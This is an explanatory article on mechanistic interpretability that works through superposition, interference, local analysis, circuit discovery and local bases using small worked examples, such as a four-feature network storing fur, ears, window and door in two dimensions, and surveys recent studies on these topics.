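# Studying a neural network around one behaviour: local bases, saliency maps and superposition

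## Features, superposition and what "local" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which uses numbers called weights to turn one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance what each one should stand for. A full explanation of a large network would have to cover every input it might receive, so researchers often use local analysis, which means they pick a single behaviour, such as labelling a photograph as an animal, and study the network only on inputs where that behaviour occurs. How much this can explain depends on how the network stores information about its inputs, and in particular on superposition, the storing of more features than the network has dimensions.

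### Activations, features and readouts

When an input such as a photograph or sentence passes through a layer of m neurons, each neuron produces one number, its activation. The m activations form a vector h, which we can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point in m-dimensional space. Each input gives its own h.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: that a picture contains fur, say, or that a text is in French. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so its value depends on the text alone and would be the same if no network existed. What the network contributes is a direction w for the feature, another vector with m entries. On the usual account, h is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present, each scaled by the feature's value f:

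h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

This is the linear representation hypothesis, which has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that networks store some concepts as directions, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find good support for it. The strong version, that networks store all concepts this way, is false for at least some models. They also acknowledge that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of much of this vocabulary, consider three working definitions and tentatively favour one.

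To read a feature's value from h, we take the dot product of w and h, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, so that (a, b)·(c, d) = ac + bd. If w has length 1, w·h measures how far h extends along w. Every neuron in the next layer starts by taking the dot product of h with its own weights, so it can pick out a feature in one step. Elhage and colleagues give this as a reason to expect networks to store features as directions.

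Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. A basis is a set of m directions whose weighted sums give every vector in the space, each in exactly one way. The neurons form one basis, and rotating it gives another. If the feature directions form an orthogonal basis of unit vectors, the readout is perfect, because the other features contribute zero to the dot product of w₁ with h, leaving only f₁. But a space of m dimensions can have at most m mutually orthogonal directions.

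### Superposition and interference

Once features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions have to overlap. With unit-length directions, the readout of feature i becomes

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ)

The first term is the signal. The rest is interference, the effect of other features on this readout because their directions overlap with wᵢ. Garg and colleagues distinguish positive interference, which raises the measured value, from negative interference, which lowers it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) instead uses the word for the overlap itself, defining interference as a non-zero dot product between two feature directions. The difference between overlap and interference matters for local analysis because overlap is a fixed property of the network, whereas a feature j with the value zero contributes no interference, however much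 its direction overlaps with wᵢ.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition in a strict sense, by two conditions: each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other, and some decoder recovers every feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. The second condition is needed because a thousand directions in two dimensions would overlap, but no procedure could recover a thousand values from them.

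*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that adopts this definition, uses it to distinguish superposition from polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features. The two are often confused. If two features lie along two neurons, rotating both features by 45° makes each neuron respond to both, but the feature directions stay orthogonal, so the features don't interfere. Showing superposition therefore requires checking the angles between feature directions, because neurons can be polysemantic without it.

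A network with more features than dimensions can redistribute the overlap between features but can't eliminate it. Shi and colleagues give a classical bound on this overlap. If n features are unit directions in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different features sum to at least n(n − m)/m. For four features in two dimensions, the sum is at least 4.

### Why sparsity makes it worthwhile

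If readouts were purely linear, the harm from interference would outweigh the benefit of superposition. Most networks, however, apply a nonlinear function after the dot product. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. If negative interference gives an absent feature a readout of −1, the ReLU corrects it to zero.

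Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature independently has the value 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. The two readouts, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), are correct unless both features are present. In that case the features cancel, and both readouts are 0 instead of 1. This happens with probability p² and gives each readout a squared error of 1, so the total expected squared error is 2p². A network that instead used the dimension only for the first feature and always output 0 for the second would have an expected squared error of p.

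With p at 0.01, the error is 0.0002 for the shared dimension and 0.01 for the dedicated one, a fifty-fold difference. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. This comparison slightly favours sharing, since a network that dropped the second feature could output its average value instead of 0, but at p = 0.01 this hardly changes the result. Features with small p are sparse, meaning they are zero on most inputs. The ReLU is essential here, because the best linear readout of the same h leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how sparse the features are.

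Elhage and colleagues found that networks arrive at this arrangement through ordinary training. They trained small networks to compress 20 synthetic features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the networks represented the five most important and dropped the others. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them, starting with less important ones and at first storing them in antipodal pairs, which point in exactly opposite directions. A version without the final ReLU represented only five features at every level of sparsity.

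They explain this by splitting the average error by the number of features active at once. When features are very sparse, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the average. With one active feature, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds no error. Negative interference causes error only when several features are active, and such inputs quickly become rare as features get sparser. If 20 independent features are each active on 1% of inputs, fewer than 2% of inputs have two or more active.

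*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) makes the same point in terms of space. Features that combine freely produce an enormous number of combinations, and a network must keep all of them distinguishable. If most combinations rarely occur, they leave "holes" that the network can use to store something else.

The number of features a layer can store depends mainly on how many are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k out of n features are active on any input, a width growing as k² log n is enough for linear readouts to recover every feature to a fixed accuracy, and that the width cannot be much smaller. Nonlinear decoding can work with a width of order k log(n/k). In both cases the required width grows only logarithmically with n, so a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons. The width grows much faster with k, and under linear readout, doubling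 k roughly quadruples it.

Assuming that features are sparse and independent is a simplification. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on records of which words appear in each passage of Wikipedia, and found that interference between correlated features can help. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas", and this contribution is usually right because the two words often appear together. Treating interference as noise for a ReLU to remove is most accurate when features are sparse and only weakly correlated.

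### Four features in two dimensions

A small network makes all this concrete. Elhage and colleagues imagine an image classifier with one bundle of features for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). Keep two from each bundle and store them in two dimensions:

- fur: (1, 0)
- ears: (0, 1)
- window: (−1, 0)
- door: (0, −1)

Fur and ears occur together, as do window and door. The two features in each pair have directions at right angles, which is how trained toy networks tend to place features that occur together, according to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). Fur points opposite to window, and ears point opposite to door. The activation vector is h = (fur − window, ears − door), and each feature has the readout ReLU(w·h). Real networks usually add a constant, called a bias, before applying the ReLU,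 but here the bias is zero.

Now suppose that an image has fur = 1 and nothing else, so h = (1, 0).

| Feature | True value | w·h | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ears | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| window | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four final outputs are correct, even though the fur and window directions have a dot product of −1, the strongest overlap two directions can have.

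If fur and window appear in the same picture, each with the value 1, h becomes (0, 0). All four outputs are then zero, as for an empty picture, and no decoder could tell the two pictures apart. Unequal values cancel only partly. With fur at 0.8 and window at 0.3, h is (0.5, 0), so the fur readout is 0.5 and the window readout is 0. No other layout would reduce the total overlap, because these four directions already achieve the minimum of 4.

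The same example illustrates the gradient, which lists how fast an output changes as each input changes on its own. The fur output equals ReLU(fur − window). At fur = 1, with the other inputs at zero, its gradient with respect to fur, ears, window and door is (1, 0, −1, 0). A small increase in fur raises the output by the same amount, a small increase in window lowers it by the same amount, and ears and door have no effect. The ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative ones, so a gradient is reliable only until some ReLU switches from one slope to the other. For example, at fur = 0.5, with the other inputs at zero, the gradient predicts that raising window to 0.8 will give a fur output of −0.3, but the actual output is 0.

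### Two kinds of neighbourhood

Local analysis studies a network only where a chosen behaviour occurs. The neighbourhood is the set of inputs to which its findings are meant to apply. Global analysis instead aims for a description that holds for every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* presents the ambitious hope of reading a whole network the way one reads a computer program, and names superposition as an obstacle to doing so directly from the weights.

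Researchers use two kinds of neighbourhood, the smaller of which is a single input. Sharkey and colleagues write that a family of "local attribution methods" arose from the question of why a model made one particular decision. A gradient is also local in this sense, since it describes the network at one point and in the surrounding region where no ReLU switches. *Circuit Tracing* works at the same scale, drawing a graph of a language model's computation on a given prompt.

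The larger neighbourhood is a narrow family of inputs, such as all photographs of animals. Elhage and colleagues suggest that for certain families, a researcher might assume that the active features aren't in superposition with one another, even though the network as a whole uses superposition. They call this a "local non-superposition" assumption and say it might be possible if their results from toy models carry over to real networks.

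In the four-feature network, the single input might be fur = 1, with h = (1, 0). The family would be every combination of fur and ears with window and door at zero. A finding about the single input may not hold for the next photograph, even if it is exactly right for the first. Studying the family covers more inputs, but someone has to decide which inputs belong to it. That is hard for a picture of a cat at a window, which has the cat features but also a nonzero value for window.

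Neuroscientists use "local" for something different. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) defines a local code as one in which each item has its own neuron or small set of neurons, and no neuron helps represent more than one item. Olah gives the example of a separate neuron for every combination of shape and colour. Items in a local code don't interfere with each other, but N on-off neurons can represent at most N items, whereas four neurons used in every combination can distinguish sixteen. Local analysis is a researcher's choice about which inputs to study, and it can be done whatever code the network uses.

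The two meanings of "local" are easy to confuse. The four-feature network doesn't have a local code, because its first neuron goes up with fur and down with window. But on photographs of animals, the first neuron tracks only fur and the second only ears. Within that neighbourhood the network seems to have one neuron per concept, and its activations don't show that the same two neurons also store window and door. If only a few features are active near a given behaviour, can a researcher ignore superposition there, and what would they lose by doing so?

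## Why a narrow neighbourhood is easier to analyse

Narrowing the inputs simplifies the analysis in three ways. The network's response becomes nearly linear, fewer features are active to interfere with one another, and there are fewer connections to trace. Each simplification depends on a different assumption, and they don't all disappear at the same rate as the neighbourhood grows.

### A nearly linear network

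If f is a network, x an input and d a small change to that input, then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d

Here J is the Jacobian, a table in which each row is the gradient of one output at x. The approximation gets worse as d grows if the function is smoothly curved, but for a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, it is exact until d is large enough to switch one of them on or off.

In the four-feature network, every picture in which fur exceeds window and ears exceed door has a fur output of fur − window, an ears output of ears − door, and zero for the other two outputs. The formulas are the same throughout this region, so J is too. The network has four such regions, one for each combination of signs of the two entries of h.

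For all inputs that produce the same on-off pattern of neurons, a ReLU network is affine, which means it applies the same linear map and adds the same constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that these inputs form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N patterns, so 100 neurons allow up to about 10^30.

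Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed using these regions as the basic units of explanation. Two regions that share a boundary differ in the state of a single neuron, so their affine maps are usually similar, and a cluster of nearby regions could count as one neighbourhood. To test this on InceptionV1, an image classifier, they counted the neurons that differ in state between the activations of two images and divided by the distance between those activations. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network. So a family such as "photographs of dogs" covers many regions, and no single J describes it exactly. Black and colleagues weren't sure that their approach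 was worthwhile, since it replaces feature directions that hold everywhere with directions that hold only locally.

Language models need a further step because most of them are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token. Components called attention heads move information between tokens by taking weighted averages of their vectors, with weights computed from the same vectors. Transformers also normalise each vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. Both operations make the output depend on the input in a curved way, so there are no flat-sided regions to find.

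Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gets around this by running the model on one prompt, recording the attention weights, the normalising divisors and the nonlinear part of each activation function, and treating them all as constants. The remaining computation is linear, and the output is the sum of each token's input vector multiplied by its own matrix. The sum has no added constant because the models he studied have no bias terms in their linear layers.

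A single neuron illustrates what freezing does. The Swish function, common in recent models, multiplies x by sigmoid(x), a factor between 0 and 1. At x = 2 the factor is 0.881, so the output is 1.762. Freezing the factor gives the linear map 0.881x, which reproduces this output exactly. The true slope of Swish at x = 2 is 1.091, and multiplying 2 by that slope gives 2.18 instead of 1.762. When x rises to 2.1, the actual output is 1.871. The first-order expansion, which adds 0.1 × 1.091 to the old output, also gives 1.871, whereas the frozen map gives 1.850. The frozen map accounts for the output at the chosen input, while the ordinary Jacobian (here, the slope) predicts small changes around it. A claim that a model is "locally linear" may refer to either property.

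Golden measured how well the frozen map reproduced each model's output on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", for several sizes of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The relative error was about 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit precision and 10⁻³ at 16-bit, roughly the size of rounding errors. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input didn't reproduce the output.

This accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because for any single nonzero input and any output, some matrix turns one into the other. Golden's more informative finding is that the matrices, which come from the model's own weights, have very low rank, meaning that a few directions account for nearly all of the output. Some of those directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway". But he warns that the map changes drastically a short distance away in input space, and he has to recompute it for every prompt.

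Freezing the attention weights also ignores how they change when a token changes. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives the exact Jacobian of an attention head, which includes an extra term for this effect. The term is zero when all the attention falls on one token, and it can be large when a head divides its attention between tokens with very different vectors. A frozen map can therefore show what a head moved, but not why it attended to that token. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) study why heads attend to particular tokens in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. For each head, they remove contributions from earlier components, the most influential first, until the head stops attending to the chosen token, and they treat the removed contributions as the explanation.

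### Fewer active features

Interference shrinks because few features are active on any one input. Linearity doesn't remove it. The four-feature network is exactly linear wherever fur exceeds window and ears exceed door, yet window still lowers the fur readout there.

Suppose the feature directions are random unit vectors in m dimensions. If we rotate the space so that the first of two vectors lies along the first axis, their overlap, or dot product, is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's m entries add up to 1, and every entry has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/m. The overlap therefore has a typical size of 1/√m and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

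Now let k other features be active, each with the value 1. The interference on a readout is the sum of k such overlaps. Because their signs are independent, they partly cancel, and it is their squares that add up, to k/m on average. The typical disturbance is therefore

√(k/m)

With m = 1,000, this is 0.1 when k = 10, 0.32 when k = 100, and 1 when k = 1,000, which is as large as the signal.

The formula doesn't include n, the number of features the network stores, so a network can have a lot of superposition and still give fairly clean readouts on a given input. Elhage and colleagues measure how much a feature shares its dimensions by adding up its squared overlaps with all other features. They note that if the total is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate the feature as strongly as it activates itself. For 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the total is about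 100. If we add up only the squared overlaps with 10 active features, it is 0.01, and the square root of that is the 0.1 above.

A single readout is usually fairly clean, but a large set will include some big errors. If a researcher reads all 100,000 features on an input where 10 are active, the readouts of inactive features will mostly fall between −0.2 and 0.2, but the largest will exceed 0.4 by chance. A list of the strongest readouts on one input can therefore include inactive features, particularly if the active ones are weak. If active features differ in strength, the sum of their squared values replaces k, so one feature with the value 10 disturbs a readout as much as a hundred features with the value 1.

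The weakest assumption is that directions are random. Training shapes the directions, and features that are active together are not a random sample. The real interference is smaller than √(k/m) if these features are at right angles, as they tended to be in the previous section's toy networks. It is larger if related features overlap, as with "December" and "Christmas", and some of that interference helps. Local non-superposition is a stronger assumption than the estimate makes, because it sets all overlaps among the active features to zero. The formula gives a rough idea of the error this causes, but determining the actual error requires measurements on the network itself.

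### Fewer connections

Features in one layer affect features in the next, and an explanation of a behaviour has to describe those effects. If each of two layers has 100,000 features, there are 10^10 pairs to consider. If only 100 features are active in each layer on a given input, there are 10^4 pairs to consider for that input. At one pair per second, checking all the pairs would take about 317 years, while checking only the active ones would take under three hours.

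This reduction assumes that inactive features can be ignored. That is safe for the earlier layer, since a feature with the value zero sends nothing forward. It is less safe for the later layer, where a feature may be inactive because an active earlier feature suppressed it. Including suppression means considering pairs from the 100 active earlier features to all 100,000 later ones, or 10^7 pairs. Even this list covers only what happened on this input, and it leaves out every inactive earlier feature that could have changed the output if it had been active.

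Franco and colleagues report the sizes of graphs for individual prompts, where each graph connects whole components, such as attention heads, rather than single features. One of their tasks is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". For GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, the graph for one prompt had 85 nodes and 154 edges on average. An earlier version of the method found 639 edges on the same task, so the apparent size of a local explanation depends partly on the method.

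### Choosing the inputs

The narrowest neighbourhood is a single prompt. It gives the smallest graph, but there is no way to tell from one prompt which parts of the graph would reappear on others.

Researchers can compare two prompts that differ in one respect, such as which name comes second. In activation patching, they run the model on both prompts, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. The comparison removes whatever the two prompts share, so the choice of contrast matters. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes an experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B that kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrasting prompts. On one task, after a switch to unrelated web text, only 7% of all the edges across the original and new graphs appeared in both, although the behavioural effect stayed similar. On a task about sycophancy,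 the habit of agreeing with the user, the method failed completely when the contrasting prompts lacked the target prompts' multiple-choice format.

The widest neighbourhood in common use is a task dataset with hundreds of prompts, over which researchers average each connection's score. Widening the neighbourhood affects the three simplifications differently. The frozen linear map is lost first, because it holds for only one input. The number of connections grows more gradually. If 50 prompts each activate 100 features per layer, with none in common, there are 500,000 pairs to consider, compared with 10,000 for a single prompt. Interference barely changes, because it depends on k, the number of features active on one input, and adding prompts doesn't increase k.

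Studying a wider neighbourhood can reveal that a narrow finding was incomplete. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examines how models answer questions such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier work, mostly with two or three pairs per prompt, had concluded that models look up the answer by position, here the second clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used prompts with 20 groups and tested two more possibilities, a lexical mechanism that finds the clause containing the word in the question and a reflexive mechanism that follows a pointer straight to the answer.

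To tell these mechanisms apart, they copied an activation between prompts designed so that each would give a different answer. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The other prompt then asks what Ann loves. Copying the activation that precedes its answer into the original run should produce "jam" if the activation carries Ann's position (second), "ale" if it carries her name, and "pie" if it carries a pointer to the answer.

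The model used all three mechanisms. Position dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions to the model's, a formula combining the three mechanisms scored 0.95, while position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing uniformly. The earlier studies had described their own neighbourhood reasonably well because they used lists of two, where every group is either first or last.

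### When one behaviour has two mechanisms

Indirect object identification is a harder test because the prompts look alike and the model answers all of them correctly. Franco and colleagues traced GPT-2 small on prompts where the first name is the answer ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") and prompts where the second name is the answer ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). The graphs from these traces formed two clean clusters, one for each order of names.

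Both clusters use the same late attention head to copy the answer to the output, but the head receives different information in each. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the late head attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. This can't work for "Justin", who comes first, so the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A researcher who studied only one order could describe it correctly and still be wrong about the other. Researchers also can't know in advance which difference between prompts will separate the clusters, since in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the graphs clustered by surface wording instead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also finds that different templates for one task produce different graphs, and suggests that a complete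 graph for a task may be unattainable.

Averaging over both kinds of prompt doesn't reveal the problem. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing unrelated tasks. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that reproduce a behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. They scored each circuit from 0 (no better than disabling everything) to 1 (as good as the full model). The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on addition and on questions about which object is in which box.

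| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is largely two circuits side by side, since 15% of its connections came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the boxes circuit. It still looks like a good explanation of both tasks because its score is high. A high score shows that a circuit contains enough of the model to produce the behaviour, but not whether it does so in one way or two.

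When two sets of prompts yield different circuits, the model may still be using one mechanism for both. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give strong evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for one simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare tokens also worked for common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search method was apparently selecting among interchangeable routes. The same tests did find a difference in small transformers that had learned two separate rules, so they can detect separate mechanisms.

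This weakens any argument based only on graphs looking different, including the one in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. It weakens Franco and colleagues' argument less, because they found a difference in the information reaching one head, and Makou and colleagues say they didn't test at that level of detail. However, a language model wrote the labels for that information, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

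A better test is to find a circuit on one set of prompts and try it on the other. Rai and colleagues did this for 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on both variants. In 86, only one circuit worked on both, which may mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. In the remaining 7, neither circuit transferred, which is the clearest sign of separate mechanisms. In one model, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits generally transferred less well the further apart the two positions were.

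Rai and colleagues propose using the model's own behaviour to set the boundaries, by grouping prompts with similar patterns of important connections before looking for a circuit in each group. For all 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, this mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than a random split. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which a researcher would need to know before applying a local explanation to an input outside the original dataset.

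## Local bases in small trained models

Training doesn't place feature directions at random, although the √(k/m) estimate of interference assumed random directions. Researchers can study how training places them in small networks built on synthetic features, where every feature is known in advance. In these networks, the directions of features that occur together are often at right angles to each other. These directions form a local basis, a set of orthogonal or nearly orthogonal directions that describes the activations within one neighbourhood.

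### Two sets of ten features

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that compress feature values and then reconstruct them. The compression is h = Wx, where x lists the feature values and the columns of the weight table W are the feature directions. The reconstruction is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and b is a list of biases. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of directions i and j, so WᵀW contains the overlap between every pair of feature directions.

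Their main experiment on local bases had 10 dimensions and 20 features, split into two sets of ten like the earlier bundles for animals and buildings. All ten features in a set switched on or off together, and when a set was on, each feature took its own random value between 0 and 1. After training, the entries of WᵀW between different features of the same set were close to zero. Ten directions at right angles fill a ten-dimensional space, so the network had fitted two nearly complete bases into the same space, one for each set.

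What about overlaps between the sets? Suppose that the right angles are exact and all the directions have length 1. WᵀW then has four blocks of ten rows and ten columns:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| **Set A** | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | Q |
| **Set B** | Qᵀ | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere |

Q holds the overlaps between the sets. Because the directions of set A form a complete basis, the squares of any B direction's ten overlaps with them add up to 1. The same goes for each A direction, so the squared overlaps total 20 over all ordered pairs, which is the minimum, n(n − m)/m, for n = 20 features in m = 10 dimensions. Two local bases therefore have the least total squared overlap possible for 20 unit directions, but all of it is between the two sets. Shi and colleagues describe a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. By this measure, a feature has a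 whole dimension if we count only its own set, and half a dimension if we count all 20 features.

The squared entries in each row of Q must add up to 1, but they can be distributed in different ways. Each A direction could point exactly opposite to one B direction and be at right angles to the other nine, or it could overlap with all ten by about 0.3 each, with either sign. When only set A is on, both layouts give exact readouts for set A, but they differ in the readouts for set B, which should all be zero. With opposite pairs, every B readout is zero or negative before the ReLU, so the output is exactly right. With the overlap spread out, B readouts are typically 0.58 in size before the ReLU, which removes only the negative ones.

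Two exact bases can be combined without any positive overlap only if their directions form opposite pairs. If two B directions both had negative overlaps with the same A direction, and neither had a positive overlap with any A direction, their dot product would be positive, so they could not be at right angles. Training can produce opposite pairs. When Elhage and colleagues stored two sets of three features in three dimensions, the network tended towards an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set.

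The local non-superposition assumption, that features active together don't overlap, extends this result to real networks. It works very well in the 20-feature network because, when only set A is on, h is the sum of ten directions that are nearly at right angles, so ten dot products recover all ten values. But the experiment makes these bases easy to form, because each set has exactly as many features as there are dimensions, the features in a set always occur together, and only two sets share the space.

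### When there is less room

Elhage and colleagues describe three ways a network can arrange correlated features, depending on how much room it has. With enough room, the features get directions at right angles. With less, their directions lie side by side, as close together as possible. With less still, they merge into a single direction that represents their sum and ignores their difference. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, which is convenient for local analysis because they are never active together to cancel each other out.

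They found the second preference by training networks on three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. The six directions formed a hexagon, with the two features in each pair 60° apart. The pairs could also have been placed at right angles, for example at 0° and 90°, 120° and 210°, and 240° and 330°, with the same total squared overlap of 12.

A short calculation explains the hexagon. It assumes that exactly one pair is on in each input, leaves out the bias, and shrinks all the network's directions by the common factor that minimises the error. The expected squared error, summed over all six outputs, is then as follows.

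| Layout of the three pairs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Each pair at right angles | 0.159 |
| Each pair side by side, forming a hexagon | 0.056 |
| Each pair merged, with 120° between the merged directions | 0.083 |

When the features in each pair are at right angles, the two active features don't interfere with each other, but they can strongly activate features from the other two pairs. In the hexagon, most of the interference is between the two active features. This interference always raises their readouts, so the network can correct much of it by shrinking its directions.

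Merging becomes the better choice when features are less sparse and several pairs are often on at once. In a similar experiment, Elhage and colleagues found no merged pairs when features were active on fewer than about 5% of inputs. One of the three pairs merged at roughly 5% to 15%, and all three had merged by about 25%.

Correlated features don't always have a local basis, even when a basis for each set would fit. In the hexagon, the two directions in a pair are 60° apart, so a researcher who studied only inputs with that pair active would still face superposition. If the pair has merged, no analysis of h can separate the two features, because the network has kept only their sum.

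### One axis with two meanings

In the four-feature network, fur, ears, window and door have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Elhage and colleagues trained several networks on two correlated pairs in two dimensions and found that the features in each pair were at right angles, as they are here. WᵀW is:

| | fur | ears | window | door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **fur** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
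| **ears** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **window** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **door** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

On pictures of animals, h = (fur, ears), and on pictures of buildings, h = (−window, −door). Each pair of features has an exact local basis, and both bases use the same two axes. The first axis measures fur on animal pictures and window, with the sign reversed, on building pictures.

If a researcher had studied only animals and labelled the first axis "fur", a building with window = 0.7 would give a reading of −0.7 for fur. The amount of fur can't be negative, so the reading would at least be a sign that something is wrong.

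A picture that contains both gives no such sign. If fur = 1 and window = 0.4, they partly cancel, so h = (0.6, 0) and the network outputs 0.6 for fur and 0 for window, as it would for fur = 0.6 alone. A common check on a basis measures how much of the activation it accounts for. Here it accounts for 100%, because any two directions at right angles account for everything in a plane.

The local basis correctly predicts the network's output of 0.6 here, but it would lead the researcher to conclude that the picture contains only a moderate amount of fur. In fact, the picture contains the full amount, and a window has cancelled part of its effect.

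How often this happens depends on which inputs we count. If each pair is on for 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are on for only 1 in 400, too few to matter much in training. But among inputs that contain an animal, 1 in 20 also contains a building. Mixed inputs are therefore 20 times as common in the researcher's neighbourhood as in the full data.

Leaving out every picture that contains a building would make the local basis exact again, but only a researcher who already knows that building features share these axes would think to do this. Elhage and colleagues doubt that local bases are enough to support claims about a whole network.

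### Does PCA become safe?

Researchers know the feature directions in the synthetic networks but have to find them in a real one. Elhage and colleagues suggest that local non-superposition would let researchers confidently use principal component analysis (PCA), which is hard to justify for a network in superposition. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. It uses only the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates, which measures how much the two rise and fall together.

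We can test this suggestion on fur and ears. Suppose that the two features switch on together with probability p and that, when on, they have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Such a value has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3. Over all inputs, then, each feature has a mean of p/2 and a mean square of p/3, and the average of their product is p/4. This gives

variance of each feature = p/3 − p²/4

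covariance = p/4 − p²/4 = p(1 − p)/4

The covariance is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, because the features switch on together. For two coordinates with equal variance and positive covariance, PCA always returns the scaled sum and difference of the features, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The variance is 7p/12 − p²/2 along the sum and p/12 along the difference. With p = 0.1, these are 0.053 and 0.008, so the sum carries about 86% of the variance. A researcher who took the principal components for features would report a strong feature for "fur plus ears" and a weak one for "fur minus ears", although the network represents neither as a feature of its own.

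This calculation included inputs where both features are off. Restricting the data to inputs where they are on, as in local analysis, means setting p to 1. The covariance is then zero and both variances are 1/12. Every direction in the plane has the same variance, so the pair of axes PCA returns depends only on random variation in the sample, and collecting more data doesn't change that.

The answer also depends on whether PCA subtracts the average from the data first, as it normally does. If the researcher skips this step on the active inputs, PCA again gives the sum and difference, with mean squares of 7/12 and 1/12.

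PCA can recover the features only if their directions are at right angles, they are uncorrelated within the neighbourhood, and their variances differ. For instance, if ears only ranged from 0 to 0.5, the variances of fur and ears on active inputs would be 1/12 and 1/48, their covariance would still be zero, and PCA would return both features exactly. Local non-superposition guarantees only the right angles. In real pictures, fur and ears are likely to be correlated, since a close-up of a cat makes both more prominent.

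PCA does reliably find the subspace, the set of all vectors that the active features can produce together. If ten features share a local basis in a space of 1,000 dimensions, PCA on inputs where only those features are active will reduce 1,000 numbers to ten, without any knowledge of the features. Working locally also mixes fewer features into each component. On all inputs to the four-feature network, the first principal component measures fur + ears − window − door, up to scaling, while on animals the components mix only fur and ears.

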